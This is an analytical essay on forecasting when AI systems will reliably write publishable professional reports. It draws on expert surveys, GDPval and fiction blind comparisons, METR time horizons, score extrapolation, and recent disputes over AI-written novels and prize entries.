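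In the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the pooled 50% dates for both tasks fell between the mid-2020s and the mid-2030s. About 250 people forecast each task in 2023, so these dates are much less fragile than the earlier ones. Grace and colleagues compared the dates for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and 15 had moved later. The bestseller was one of the three that moved earlier. The essay was probably among the 15, which is odd given how much language models improved over that period.

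The likely explanation is that the survey has no way to record a task as finished. Grace and colleagues kept all the 2016 tasks in the questionnaire, including any they thought AI had already done, and a pooled curve always puts its 50% date after the day of the survey. For example, Zhang and colleagues count the poker milestone as achieved in July 2019, yet the 2023 respondents still gave it a 50% date in the future. Once a task may already be feasible, a later survey date for it mostly reflects how many respondents haven't noticed or don't agree.

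### Had AI written the essay?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six and a half years after the first survey. Whether it met the essay milestone depends on how one interprets three parts of the wording.

"High grades" names no teacher and no success rate, so the milestone could mean either a single success or reliability.

The plagiarism clause has become ambiguous. In 2016 a plagiarism detector was software that compared an essay with existing texts, and a language model that composes new sentences will usually get past it. After ChatGPT came out, schools also began using software that estimates whether a machine wrote the text. If that counts as a plagiarism detector, the essay has to get past it as well, and the milestone then depends partly on how good the detection software is, which people did not have in mind in 2016.

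The word "feasible," however, makes the milestone easier to meet. The question was what a top laboratory could build within a year if it tried, and no laboratory had much reason to spend a year on school essays, so a bad essay from ChatGPT wouldn't show that the task was infeasible. In June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Zhang and colleagues listed the essay among the tasks that might be feasible, and added that they knew of nobody who had run the test. Their 2019 wording doesn't count untested abilities.

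On most readings, AI systems reached the essay milestone in 2022 or a little earlier, three or four years before the pooled 50% date. The date could be much later only if the milestone requires fooling AI detectors or near-perfect reliability. Language models have since drafted most of a long review that RAND accepted, so it would be strange to argue in October 2026 that they still can't write a school essay.

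The experts who gave dates in 2016 did better than the pooled forecast. Their median date for a 50% chance was mid-2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, while those who gave probabilities put the chance by 2026 at only 25%. This is some evidence for giving experts a probability and asking for the date, but it is only one case.

In 2023, Patrick Levermore scored all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey and judged that ten had been achieved, with a range of 7 to 15. Six to eight of the tasks had pooled 50% dates by the end of 2023, but the forecasts implied a somewhat higher expected total, because each task with a later date had some chance of being achieved early. The experts' forecasts look good if the count is ten, somewhat too optimistic if it is seven, and too cautious if it is fifteen, so the verdict depends on what counts as achieving a task.

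The bestseller milestone is harder to score because "good enough" to reach the list describes the quality of a manuscript, but the only available test is whether people buy the book. The 2019 wording removes this problem by requiring the novel to reach the list. Leaving aside disputed cases of hidden AI authorship, traders on Manifold settled a similar question as "no" at the end of 2025. That result fits the median 2019 answers, which gave a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2034, but it would also fit much more pessimistic answers.

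### Milestones with clearer outcomes

Milestones in games are easier to judge than milestones in essay writing, because games have clear winners. Zhang and colleagues found that AI had met two of the 2016 milestones by January 2022. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals at poker, and DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on the full set of Atari games.

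| | Result published | 50% date, averaging probabilities | 50% date, median parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | July 2019 | early 2020 | mid-2021 |
| Atari | March 2020 | early 2025 | late 2033 |

The experts' forecast for Atari was off by five years or nearly fourteen, depending on how one pools the same answers. That difference of almost nine years is close to the ten-year difference for the bestseller, and the outcome for Atari is known. Averaging the probabilities came closer in these two cases, which slightly favours the simpler method.

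Even these milestones require some judgement. The 2016 wording for poker required an AI able to win the World Series, which Pluribus never entered. DeepMind's StarCraft program reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server, but Zhang and colleagues did not count the milestone as met because it required beating the best players.

Other forecasts were too early. The 2016 respondents expected AI to beat the best people at Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, by mid-2019, but it still hadn't by June 2022. The organisers of the annual competition thought current methods suited the game poorly, but perhaps the task was feasible and no large laboratory had made the effort.

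The tables that Zhang and colleagues published allow a rough check of the tail estimates as well. They give the median 10%, 50% and 90% dates for 20 of the 2016 milestones, from the respondents who answered in dates. Using their strict count of two achievements by January 2022:

| | Dates already past by January 2022 | Milestones that arrived in time | Expected if well calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
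| 10% dates | 17 | 1 (Atari) | 1.7 |
| 50% dates | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 90% dates | 1 | 1 (poker) | 0.9 |

The 10% dates look fine. The 50% dates look too early, but poker missed its date by only about a month. None of the five milestones was reached by its 50% date, which would have a 3% chance of happening if the forecasts were calibrated and independent. If the poker system Pluribus had come out a few weeks sooner, there would have been one success, and the chance of doing no better would have been 19%. Only one 90% date had passed, so the table gives almost no evidence about late arrivals.

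Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison using full curves. The 2016 forecasts implied 3.9 achievements by January 2022, with a 95% range of 1 to 7, and two happened. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65, with a range of 0 to 4, and one happened. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the test isn't very demanding, since any count from one to seven would have been consistent with the 2016 forecasts.

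The direction of the errors seems to depend on the type of task. Researchers in 2016 were too cautious about the essay, and much too cautious about mathematics. They put the 50% date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition at 2050, yet Grace and colleagues note that DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2024. They were too optimistic about Angry Birds, and probably about folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant, which they expected by early 2022. Experts may underestimate progress in language and mathematics and overestimate it for anything involving physical objects, but this is only a reasonable guess, because there are so few tasks and the pattern was picked out afterwards.

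Judging forecasts only by milestones that have been met also creates a selection effect. In 2022, nearly all of those milestones would have arrived earlier than forecast, because the late ones hadn't happened yet. A fair score has to include unmet milestones too.

### Thirty-two tasks can amount to three

Suppose experts give each of ten language tasks a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2022, and six of them arrive. If the tasks were independent, the chance of six or more arriving would be about 1 in 7,000, and the forecasts would look very poor. But a single advance in language models might make all six possible at once. If the experts gave that advance a 10% chance, the six arrivals together count as one event that they expected one time in ten.

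Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. For $n$ outcomes with an average correlation of $\rho$ between pairs,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 32 tasks and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 3.1. The standard error on the share of tasks that beat their 10% dates is then about 17 percentage points, compared with 5 if the tasks were independent. With an error that large, 25% of the tasks could easily beat their 10% dates by chance.

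The 90% dates are hard to check, mainly because most are still in the future. In the table of 20 milestones, only six of these dates had passed by October 2026. The 90% date is 2031 for the essay and 2066 for the bestseller. A magazine that wants to use these surveys to learn whether experts' late dates are late enough will have to wait a long time.

### Who answered, and who didn't

In 2016, 21% of the researchers invited took part. In 2019, 20% did, but only 296 people, or 11% of those invited, gave forecasts that Zhang and colleagues could use. In 2022, 17% took part, and in 2023, 15% did.

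Low response rates matter only if non-respondents hold different views. Grace and colleagues looked up a sample of non-respondents and found that they had been in the field longer (11.1 years versus 8.6) and had about 65% more citations. Among respondents, neither seniority nor citations predicted when they expected general human-level AI, which is somewhat reassuring. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected it much earlier than others did, but response rates in 2016 were similar across regions. In the group that Zhang and colleagues recontacted in 2019, however, only 14% of respondents had first degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of non-respondents, which may have pushed that group's forecasts later.

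The 79% of invitees who didn't answer the 2016 survey might have given different forecasts, and there is no way to check. If they would on average have given the essay a chance 20 percentage points higher than respondents did, the average for everyone invited would be about 16 points higher than the survey's. Later rounds offered payment and kept the invitation vague, so that people with strong views about AI's future wouldn't be especially likely to reply. In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would surpass people, so the survey doesn't seem to have attracted mainly enthusiasts.

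A larger limitation is that everyone invited publishes machine-learning research. They had no particular reason to know how history teachers grade or what makes novels sell, and forecasting these milestones requires that knowledge as much as knowledge of AI.

### How much to discount the surveys

There is a good case for ignoring the surveys altogether. Grace and colleagues designed the 2016 questionnaire to take 12 minutes, and it covered general AI, jobs and safety as well as the tasks, so respondents perhaps spent a minute on the essay forecast. In 2023, 206 respondents gave a lower probability of a milestone arriving by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Answers also change with the format of the question. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between how soon people expected the individual milestones and how soon they expected human-level AI, which is hard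 to reconcile with each respondent having a coherent view of AI progress. Experts in other fields have a poor forecasting record too. Grace and colleagues cite a long-running study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation.

They reply that technical progress is often more regular than politics, so researchers who see the trends may be able to extrapolate from them. They also argue that the average of many noisy guesses can be much better than a typical guess. Grace and colleagues add that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an informed guess, but warn against treating the results as a reliable guide to the truth.

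The forecast dates have so far carried some information, but most of their apparent precision is illusory. The essay forecast was off by three or four years, which is not bad for a prediction made nearly a decade ahead. The same people were badly wrong about the Putnam competition, but by 2019 researchers had moved that forecast 29 years earlier, which was the right direction.

The table applies the past errors to the sample milestone. For each of four milestones, it divides the actual wait by the wait forecast in the 2016 survey (averaging probabilities), then multiplies the invented panel's median of 7.5 years by that ratio.

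| | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Ratio | Panel's median, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 8.8 years | 3.8 years | 0.43 | 3.2 years |
| Essay (if ChatGPT counts) | 9.6 years | 6.5 years | 0.68 | 5.1 years |
| Poker | 3.6 years | 3.1 years | 0.86 | 6.5 years |
| Angry Birds | 3 years | more than 6 years | more than 2 | more than 15 years |

Four hand-picked milestones can't justify moving the median, particularly since the only one about writing depends on a disputed verdict, but they do suggest how wide the range should be. The panel's 10% and 90% dates were 2.5 and 25 years away, a range that covers every row of the table. Dates 6 and 9 years away would have implied far more accuracy than earlier forecasters achieved.

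The Angry Birds example also shows a gap in the panel's question. Systems could be good enough to pass the test of 100 commissions for years before anyone organises and pays for it. The panel's organiser should therefore ask the panelists for two dates, when a system could pass and when one will have passed.

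## Blind comparisons of AI and professional writing

How soon an AI system could pass the test of 100 commissions depends partly on how good AI writing already is. The most direct evidence comes from blind comparisons, in which a judge compares an AI system's work with a professional's on the same brief without knowing which is which.

### Office work judged by people in the same job

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office work, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied finished products to compare with the AI's. The occupations include lawyers, editors, and a combined category of news analysts, reporters and journalists.

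Human graders from the relevant occupation judge a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. They rate the AI's work as better than, as good as or worse than the professional's, and average over an hour per comparison. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time. Gizmodo reports rates of 38.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 12.4% for its older GPT-4o.

Those models are now more than a year old, and scores have risen quickly. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a score of 70.9% in December 2025. A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, also titled *GDPval*, gives the top model a combined win and tie rate of roughly 74%. LLM Reference's *GDPval*, a third-party leaderboard, lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but that figure comes from OpenAI.

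Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI systems, ran its own version of GDPval on later models and found GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 about level. Its Elo-style ratings rank models against each other, so they don't by themselves show how often the models beat professionals. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, but this measures efficiency rather than quality.

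These scores are comparable only if they treat ties the same way, and Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports scores both with and without ties. Even the original paper is unclear about ties. Its cost analysis defines the win rate as the share of AI work rated *better* than the professional's and gives GPT-5 a rate of 39.0%, almost exactly Gizmodo's figure for wins and ties combined.

The results for writing jobs are much less reliable than the overall score. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* lists editors among the occupations whose tasks the 2025 models matched or outpaced, but the graded subset has only five tasks for editors and five for journalists. With three attempts at each task and three graders per attempt, each model has 45 comparisons per occupation, all on the same five tasks. If a model is really better on three of the five,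 the 95% interval for its share of all such tasks runs from about 15% to 95%. According to Gizmodo, Claude Opus 4.1's score ranged from 81% in one occupation to 2% in another, and with only five tasks per occupation, some of that spread is probably chance.

Win rates also varied by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that they were lowest on plain text, at 14% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 22% for GPT-5, while Claude won 46% on PDFs. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the gap may reflect the tasks more than the format, though it could also mean that the models were weak at prose and good at layout. The low plain-text rates are also compatible with good results for editors, whose finished work may mostly be formatted documents.

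GDPval's tasks, like the sample milestone's, supply the material, so the writer doesn't have to contact sources. But GDPval's requests are unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. A trade editor's brief may be only two lines long, so the milestone's test should use real editors' briefs.

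Other tests of AI at work are less useful for forecasting progress in writing. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures the automation of remote work, which includes so much besides writing that a forecaster can't use its overall score to date a writing milestone. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) point out that GDPval covers less than 5% of US occupations, and offer a suite that covers all 1,016. Language models score that suite, so it can't replace blind human judges. In GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

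According to Columbia Journalism Review, journalists can't tell from existing benchmarks which models suit news work, or how well the outputs meet standards of accuracy and accountability. Researchers at Northwestern University brought 23 journalists together to imagine what a "news benchmark" would look like.

### Fiction judged by trained and untrained readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared how well writers and AI models imitate literary styles. Writers trained on master of fine arts (MFA) programmes at leading US universities wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 famous authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained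 it further) on that author's complete works.

The judges were 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers. The MFA-trained readers had also written the human excerpts, but none judged their own. For each pair, a reader chose which excerpt was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The table shows how often they chose the AI's excerpt.

| | Quality, prompted AI | Quality, fine-tuned AI | Style, prompted AI | Style, fine-tuned AI |
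|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues published the fine-tuned percentages. For the prompted models they give odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers must choose one or the other, and choose the AI with probability $p$, that is

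$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The trained readers' ratio of 0.13 for quality therefore means that they chose the prompted AI about 27% of the time. Treating 0.13 as ordinary odds would wrongly give about 12%.

General readers slightly preferred the prose of prompted models, while trained readers rejected it almost three times out of four. Trained readers also agreed with each other more about the quality of the prompted excerpts. They scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and general readers scored 0.08. Working editors presumably judge more like the trained readers, so a forecaster who wants to predict acceptance by editors should give little weight to a survey of the public.

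Fine-tuning then reversed the trained readers' verdict, at a median cost of $81 per author. The first result had therefore measured what these models did when prompted, which was much less than they were capable of. Current models might do better on the prompted test, but results from 2024 models can't show whether they would.

The reversal may have occurred because the fine-tuned excerpts were harder to recognise as AI text. Detection software flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and trained readers disliked prompted excerpts more when the software rated them more likely to be AI text. Clichés accounted for part of the effect. The readers may have been responding to bad prose, or to prose they recognised as a machine's. GDPval's blind comparisons have the same weakness, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to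 itself by name.

The study is stronger evidence about AI's prose style than about its ability to write trade reports. Its 450-word fiction excerpts don't test whether a model quotes sources accurately, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the models of the time couldn't keep a long narrative coherent on their own. They also leave out the cost of the human work needed to turn such excerpts into a book.

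### Why a 50% win rate isn't reliability

Two systems can have the same win rate against professionals even if one is much less reliable. Suppose systems X and Y each win half of their comparisons with a professional reporter. X writes a superb report half the time and invents its sources the other half. Y writes a competent report every time, and graders are evenly split on whether its report or the reporter's is better. An editor could publish 50 of X's next 100 reports and all 100 of Y's.

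GPT-5's results show how far apart the two measures can be. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic" (roughly 3% were catastrophic). In another 23%, the experts judged the AI's work better than the professional's, and in most of the rest they judged it acceptable but weaker.

GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, and its work was unfit for use in an estimated 18% of all cases. If everything that won or tied was usable, about 82% of its work was usable. That assumption may be wrong, because a grader can prefer the AI's version without checking whether anybody could publish it. Even this generous figure is well short of the sample milestone's 95%, though it is much closer than the 39% of comparisons that GPT-5 won or tied.

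Invented sources are harder to count. In their written reasons, graders mentioned factual errors in 2.2% of GPT-5's work and 2.7% of Claude Opus 4.1's. But these figures cover only errors that a grader noticed and thought worth mentioning, and a grader who doesn't look up each reference will miss a fictitious one. RAND's researchers found the invented references in the review by checking every reference. A test for reliable professional writing needs a similar audit, separate from judging which text reads better.

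Win rates also hide how much rewriting remains. In GDPval an average task takes a professional 404 minutes, and reviewing an AI attempt takes 109. Suppose a professional reviews one attempt, keeps it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the job from scratch. The expected time is

$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the AI's working time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the professional's time and $w$ the share of attempts that are good enough. For GPT-5, with $w$ at 39%, this comes to 360 minutes, so the professional works only 1.12 times as fast as before, although GPT-5 itself took under five minutes. At 95% the speed-up would be about three. The review time then dominates, because someone still has to read all the drafts to find the bad one in twenty.

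### What 95 successes in 100 show

Counting acceptable reports measures reliability directly, but 100 reports is still a small sample. If editors accept 95 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the system's true success rate is about 89% to 98%. A system at the bottom of that range would get 95 or more acceptances only about one time in forty, and a system at the top would get 95 or fewer equally rarely.

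A magazine that publishes 1,000 such reports a year should therefore expect between about 20 and 110 unusable ones. To know the failure rate to within one percentage point, it would have to test about 1,800 commissions. To be 95% sure only that the success rate is above 95%, it would need 59 successes in a row, or a longer run with a few failures.

These figures hold only if the commissions are independent and typical. For example, a hundred reports on container shipping would mostly show how well the system writes about that subject.

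Reliability also falls when a job has several steps. Writing a report might involve ten, such as reading the brief, picking out figures, checking them, choosing an angle and writing a headline. If the system does each correctly 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it completes all ten with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

A system would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time to complete 95% of the reports. This is one reason a system can look excellent on every part of a job and still fail to complete the job.

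Independence is a strong assumption here too. The overall rate would stay at 95% if all the failures fell on the same difficult commissions, but drop to 50% if no two fell on the same one. A system that checks its draft against the sources can also repair earlier mistakes, which would make its success rate higher than the calculated one. The forecaster should ask experts about the finished report and use the step-by-step arithmetic only to check whether their answers are plausible.

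### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR measures how AI systems' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It gives a system tasks that take skilled people known amounts of time, from seconds to many hours, and fits a curve to the results. The *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. A 50% horizon of two hours means the system succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may finish in minutes.

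Most published horizons use 50% success. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in support of an 80% horizon roughly four times shorter. Ord's analysis assumes that a system has a constant chance of failing per minute of human work, so that success halves with every additional 50% horizon $T$. Taken strictly, that assumption makes the 80% horizon about three times shorter. A second curve, a logistic in the logarithm of task length, can be set to give a factor of exactly four:

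$$p_{\text{constant}}(t) = 2^{-t/T} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{logistic}}(t) = \frac{1}{1 + t/T}$$

The table applies both to a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Success rate | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 4 hours |
| 95% | 71 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |

A system described in headlines as "16-hour" could therefore meet the sample milestone's reliability only on tasks of about an hour. The figures in the last two rows are much less certain than those in the first two, because they depend on the shape of the curve where failures are rare.

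METR's tasks are mainly software and research engineering, and they no longer measure recent systems well. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026). When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs. METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report on the test.

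### Can the software trend date a writing milestone?

To turn a horizon into a date for the sample milestone, suppose an experienced reporter needs six hours to write a 1,500-word report from supplied material. A system that succeeds on six-hour tasks 95% of the time would need a 50% horizon of about 81 hours on the constant-failure curve or 114 hours on the logistic one. Growing from a 16-hour horizon to either length takes 2.3 to 2.8 doublings.

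Margondai and colleagues report that the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth may have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, the system would reach the required level between October 2026 and November 2027. The invented panel's 50% date is in 2034.

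Some evidence supports this calculation. Margondai and colleagues report broadly similar doubling rates in nine benchmark domains, so the pace may not be limited to software. In GDPval, win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, as expected if AI systems have a time horizon.

But even if writing improves at the same pace as programming, we can't infer its starting point from programming tasks. If the 50% horizon for reports was one hour in March 2026 instead of 16, the system would need four more doublings, which would add about a year at the faster rate and more than two years at the slower one.

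Length doesn't seem to be what makes writing hard for AI systems. Chakrabarty and colleagues' excerpts were at most 450 words, and trained readers still preferred the human version 73% of the time on quality. Fine-tuning, which cost $81, took the AI from losing to winning at the same length. If a horizon for fiction existed, fine-tuning would have moved it from below the study's shortest task to above it.

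Success is also less well defined for writing than for code. A program can often check whether code works, and running it again gives the same verdict, but a second editor may reject a report that the first accepted. Part of the system's apparent failure rate is therefore disagreement between editors, which METR's horizon has no term for.

For these reasons, the software trend seems useful mainly for estimating the early tail, and it would be a mistake to use its date as the median. The trend gives a concrete scenario in which AI systems reliably write trade reports within about a year. A panelist who gives that outcome almost no probability should be able to say which step of the scenario fails.

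A publisher could measure a time horizon for AI writing by commissioning reports that take reporters one, three, six and twelve hours, and having the same editors accept or reject each one. If the editors accepted AI reports at about the same rate regardless of how long such reports take reporters, the publisher would know not to use a time horizon.

### Extrapolating a series of test scores

A forecaster who has scores from the same test over several years can extrapolate those directly. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the progress of OpenAI's models on GDPval as roughly linear, but a straight line eventually passes 100%. A logistic curve avoids this by making the log-odds of success, rather than the success rate, rise in a straight line:

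$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = a + bt$$

Here $t$ is time, $a$ sets the level, and $b$ sets the speed. On this curve, going from 50% to 73% takes as long as going from 88% to 95%, because each step multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

These four GDPval scores cover almost two years. The dates for named models are release dates, and the calculation assumes that every score counts wins and ties.

| | Score | Log-odds |
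|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 12.4% | −1.96 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 38.8% | −0.46 |
| Score discussed by Arora, December 2025 | 70.9% | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 84.9% | 1.73 |

A forecaster in August 2025 with only the first two scores would have calculated a slope of 0.10 a month and predicted 49% for December and 59% for the following April. Both predictions were more than 20 points too low. The date at which the curve reaches 95% is just as sensitive to the choice of scores. It is June 2028 using the first two, February 2027 using all four, and August 2026 using the last three. Any error in the scores themselves would add to this uncertainty.

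The test may also have changed between scores. Patwardhan and colleagues ran their experiment with shorter requests on an earlier version of the 220 tasks, and they warn that its win rates don't match those in the rest of the paper. The set-up around the model also affects the score. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, together with some better tooling, raised its win rate by about five points. At the rate of progress fitted to all four scores, a gain of that size would take more than a month.

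Disagreement among judges can limit how high a system's win rate goes. In GDPval, two expert graders agreed 71% of the time. In a simple model, one piece of work is truly better and each grader recognises it with probability $q$, so two graders agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Setting this to 0.71 gives a $q$ of about 0.82. A system whose work was truly better every time would win only about 82% of its comparisons.

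GPT-5.5's reported 84.9% is already slightly above that supposed limit. Ties may explain this, since they count in the system's favour. Graders also probably agree more when one piece of work is clearly better. If so, an agreement figure measured on the 2025 models understates how much they would agree when judging newer ones. Disagreement between graders does limit scores, but one agreement figure isn't enough to determine the limit. Four scores are also too few to rule out a ceiling of 90%, and a curve with that ceiling would never reach 95%.

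The sample milestone could have the same problem. If editors reject one sound report in ten as a matter of taste, even an excellent human reporter would usually fail a test that requires 95 acceptances in 100. The organiser can check by mixing professionals' reports into the commissions without telling the editors. If the editors accept 88% of these, professionals don't meet the 95% standard either, and the publisher may prefer to forecast when AI will match the professionals.

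The acceptance rate is the right series for forecasting when AI will write 95 publishable reports in 100. Even a perfect series of GDPval scores would only help forecast when AI will win or tie 95% of comparisons, which is a different milestone. Suppose a magazine runs the sample test in October 2025 and again in October 2026, with the same kinds of brief and the same editors, who accept 40 of 100 reports the first time and 60 the second. The logistic curve through those results reaches 95% in late 2029, about three years after the second test.

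Sampling error alone makes that date very uncertain. Trials of 100 commissions could easily produce 40 and 60 if the true rates were 45% and 55%, in which case the wait would be nearly seven years, or if they were 35% and 65%, in which case it would be less than two. A third annual trial would narrow the range considerably and give the magazine its first chance to test the curve's predictions.

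## AI-written text in publishing and journalism

A magazine that hasn't run its own trials can look at what editors elsewhere have accepted. In 2026, publishers, agents and prize juries began to suspect that AI had written parts of books and stories they had praised. They had risked money or reputation on these texts, which GDPval's graders never had to do. But outsiders can't be sure who wrote the disputed texts, whereas the organiser of a blind comparison knows who wrote each one.

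### Four disputes

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and a UK edition followed in November. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that Hachette cancelled the US edition and discontinued the UK one after the New York Times published claims of AI use. Max Spero, founder of the detection company Pangram, ran a test suggesting that AI had generated 78% of the text. The Times used several detectors and pointed to gaps in logic and melodramatic adjectives. Ballard denies using AI and says an acquaintance who edited the book did. If she is right, a major publisher still released AI-written text, but the AI was revising a human draft.

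Fourteen US publishers bid for Jerry Falade's crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and a Macmillan imprint offered more than $2 million. Solym (2026) reports in *Scandale et soupçons d'IA* that an editor noticed possible signs of AI while publishers were still considering the book. Falade's agency used no detection software. It questioned him and at first found his answers credible, but dropped him on 29 July after finding inconsistencies in his account. His agent still calls the manuscript brilliant, regardless of how it was written.

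Falade says he used AI only for research and believes the accusation was racially motivated. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had run a model on his own device to look up things like the most American word for "wardrobe", according to Reporter.gr's *Συγγραφέας κινδυνεύει να χάσει συμφωνία $2 εκατ. λόγω ανησυχιών*. The tool keeps no extensive search history, so he can't use its records to clear himself. Nobody has published the disputed passages or the answers that didn't match.

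The third dispute concerns a prize-winning story published by the literary magazine Granta. Bransford (2026), in *A literary A.I. scandal arrives (This week in books)*, writes that the story has all the hallmarks of AI writing and that its author is a self-professed AI enthusiast. He describes the prize as Granta's, but links to a report that Granta had no part in choosing the winner. He does not include a reply from the story's author. Style is weak evidence of authorship, and Bransford worries more about false accusations than about AI use. He also thinks the story is very badly written. If he is right, the prize is better evidence about the judging than about how well AI writes.

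Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was either that or dying"), about a refugee's journey from Haiti to Quebec, sold over 45,000 copies within weeks of its French release, according to The Nation's *The Anatomy of a Literary Scandal*. It had also won four smaller prizes. On 21 September, an anonymous account posted Pangram results suggesting that AI had written the novel. The news agency AFP then tried seven other detectors and got conflicting results, according to Chilevisión's *Escándalo literario en Francia*. Four days after the accusation, the jury of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, dropped the novel from its longlist. The jury called it "in all likelihood, very largely the product of artificial intelligence", and also cited plagiarism in Orélien's earlier work, for which he has apologised. Two days before the decision, the jury's president had said that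 he liked the novel very much and had never suspected AI while reading it, according to Bouhadjera (2026), in *Le prix Goncourt exclut le roman de Thélyson Orélien*.

On 21 October, Orélien's Quebec publisher, Boréal, announced that an outside analysis had found traces of AI markers in the metadata of some working drafts. It ended the relationship. Bouhadjera (2026) notes in *Thélyson Orélien* that Boréal didn't identify the software or say what it had done to the files. The publisher expects never to know how much of the novel involved AI, according to Global News' *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after saying it found evidence*. Orélien says that he finished a first draft in 2019, that he used AI only for research, and that a machine created none of the sentences.

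A forecaster can learn from these four cases without deciding who is telling the truth in each. Suppose each has a 30% chance that AI wrote most of the text. If the cases were independent, there would be a 76% chance that it did so in at least one, though they aren't fully independent because two involve the same detector. Still, a panelist who assumes that professional editors and judges always recognise AI prose should probably reconsider.

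### How much AI text is in books

The figure of about half of new books on Amazon comes from Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen ebooks through Pangram and counted a book as AI if Pangram didn't rate its preview fully human. The share was near zero until the end of 2022. It then rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% during 2025. (The lower figures in the press, 23% for 2023 and about half for 2025, may be averages for the whole year.)

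Two checks support the estimate. The sample included 9,923 books from 2020 to 2022, nearly all published before ChatGPT's release, and Pangram flagged almost none of them. Monthly releases on Amazon also rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. If AI accounts for all the growth, about two thirds of the late-2025 releases are AI books, close to the share Pangram detected.

Missed cases could make the true share higher. If a detector catches a share $s$ of AI books and wrongly flags a share $f$ of human ones, and the true share of AI books is $\pi$, the share it reports is

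$$r = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

When the false-positive rate $f$ is near zero, a reported AI share of 50% implies a true share of about 56% if the detector catches 90% of AI books, and 62.5% if it catches 80%. A detector that checks only a 1,000-word preview can also miss AI text later in the book.

A second study, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found a much lower share, using a stricter definition and different books. It tested complete novels and matched them to daily sales records.

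| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | Amazon ebooks in 30 categories | 14,419 self-published genre novels |
| Release dates | 2020 to 2025 | January 2023 to March 2026 |
| Text tested | 1,000-word preview | Whole book |
| Counted as AI | Any preview not rated fully human | More than 25% of the text |
| Share | Over half of 2025 releases | 20% of the whole sample (37% had some AI text) |

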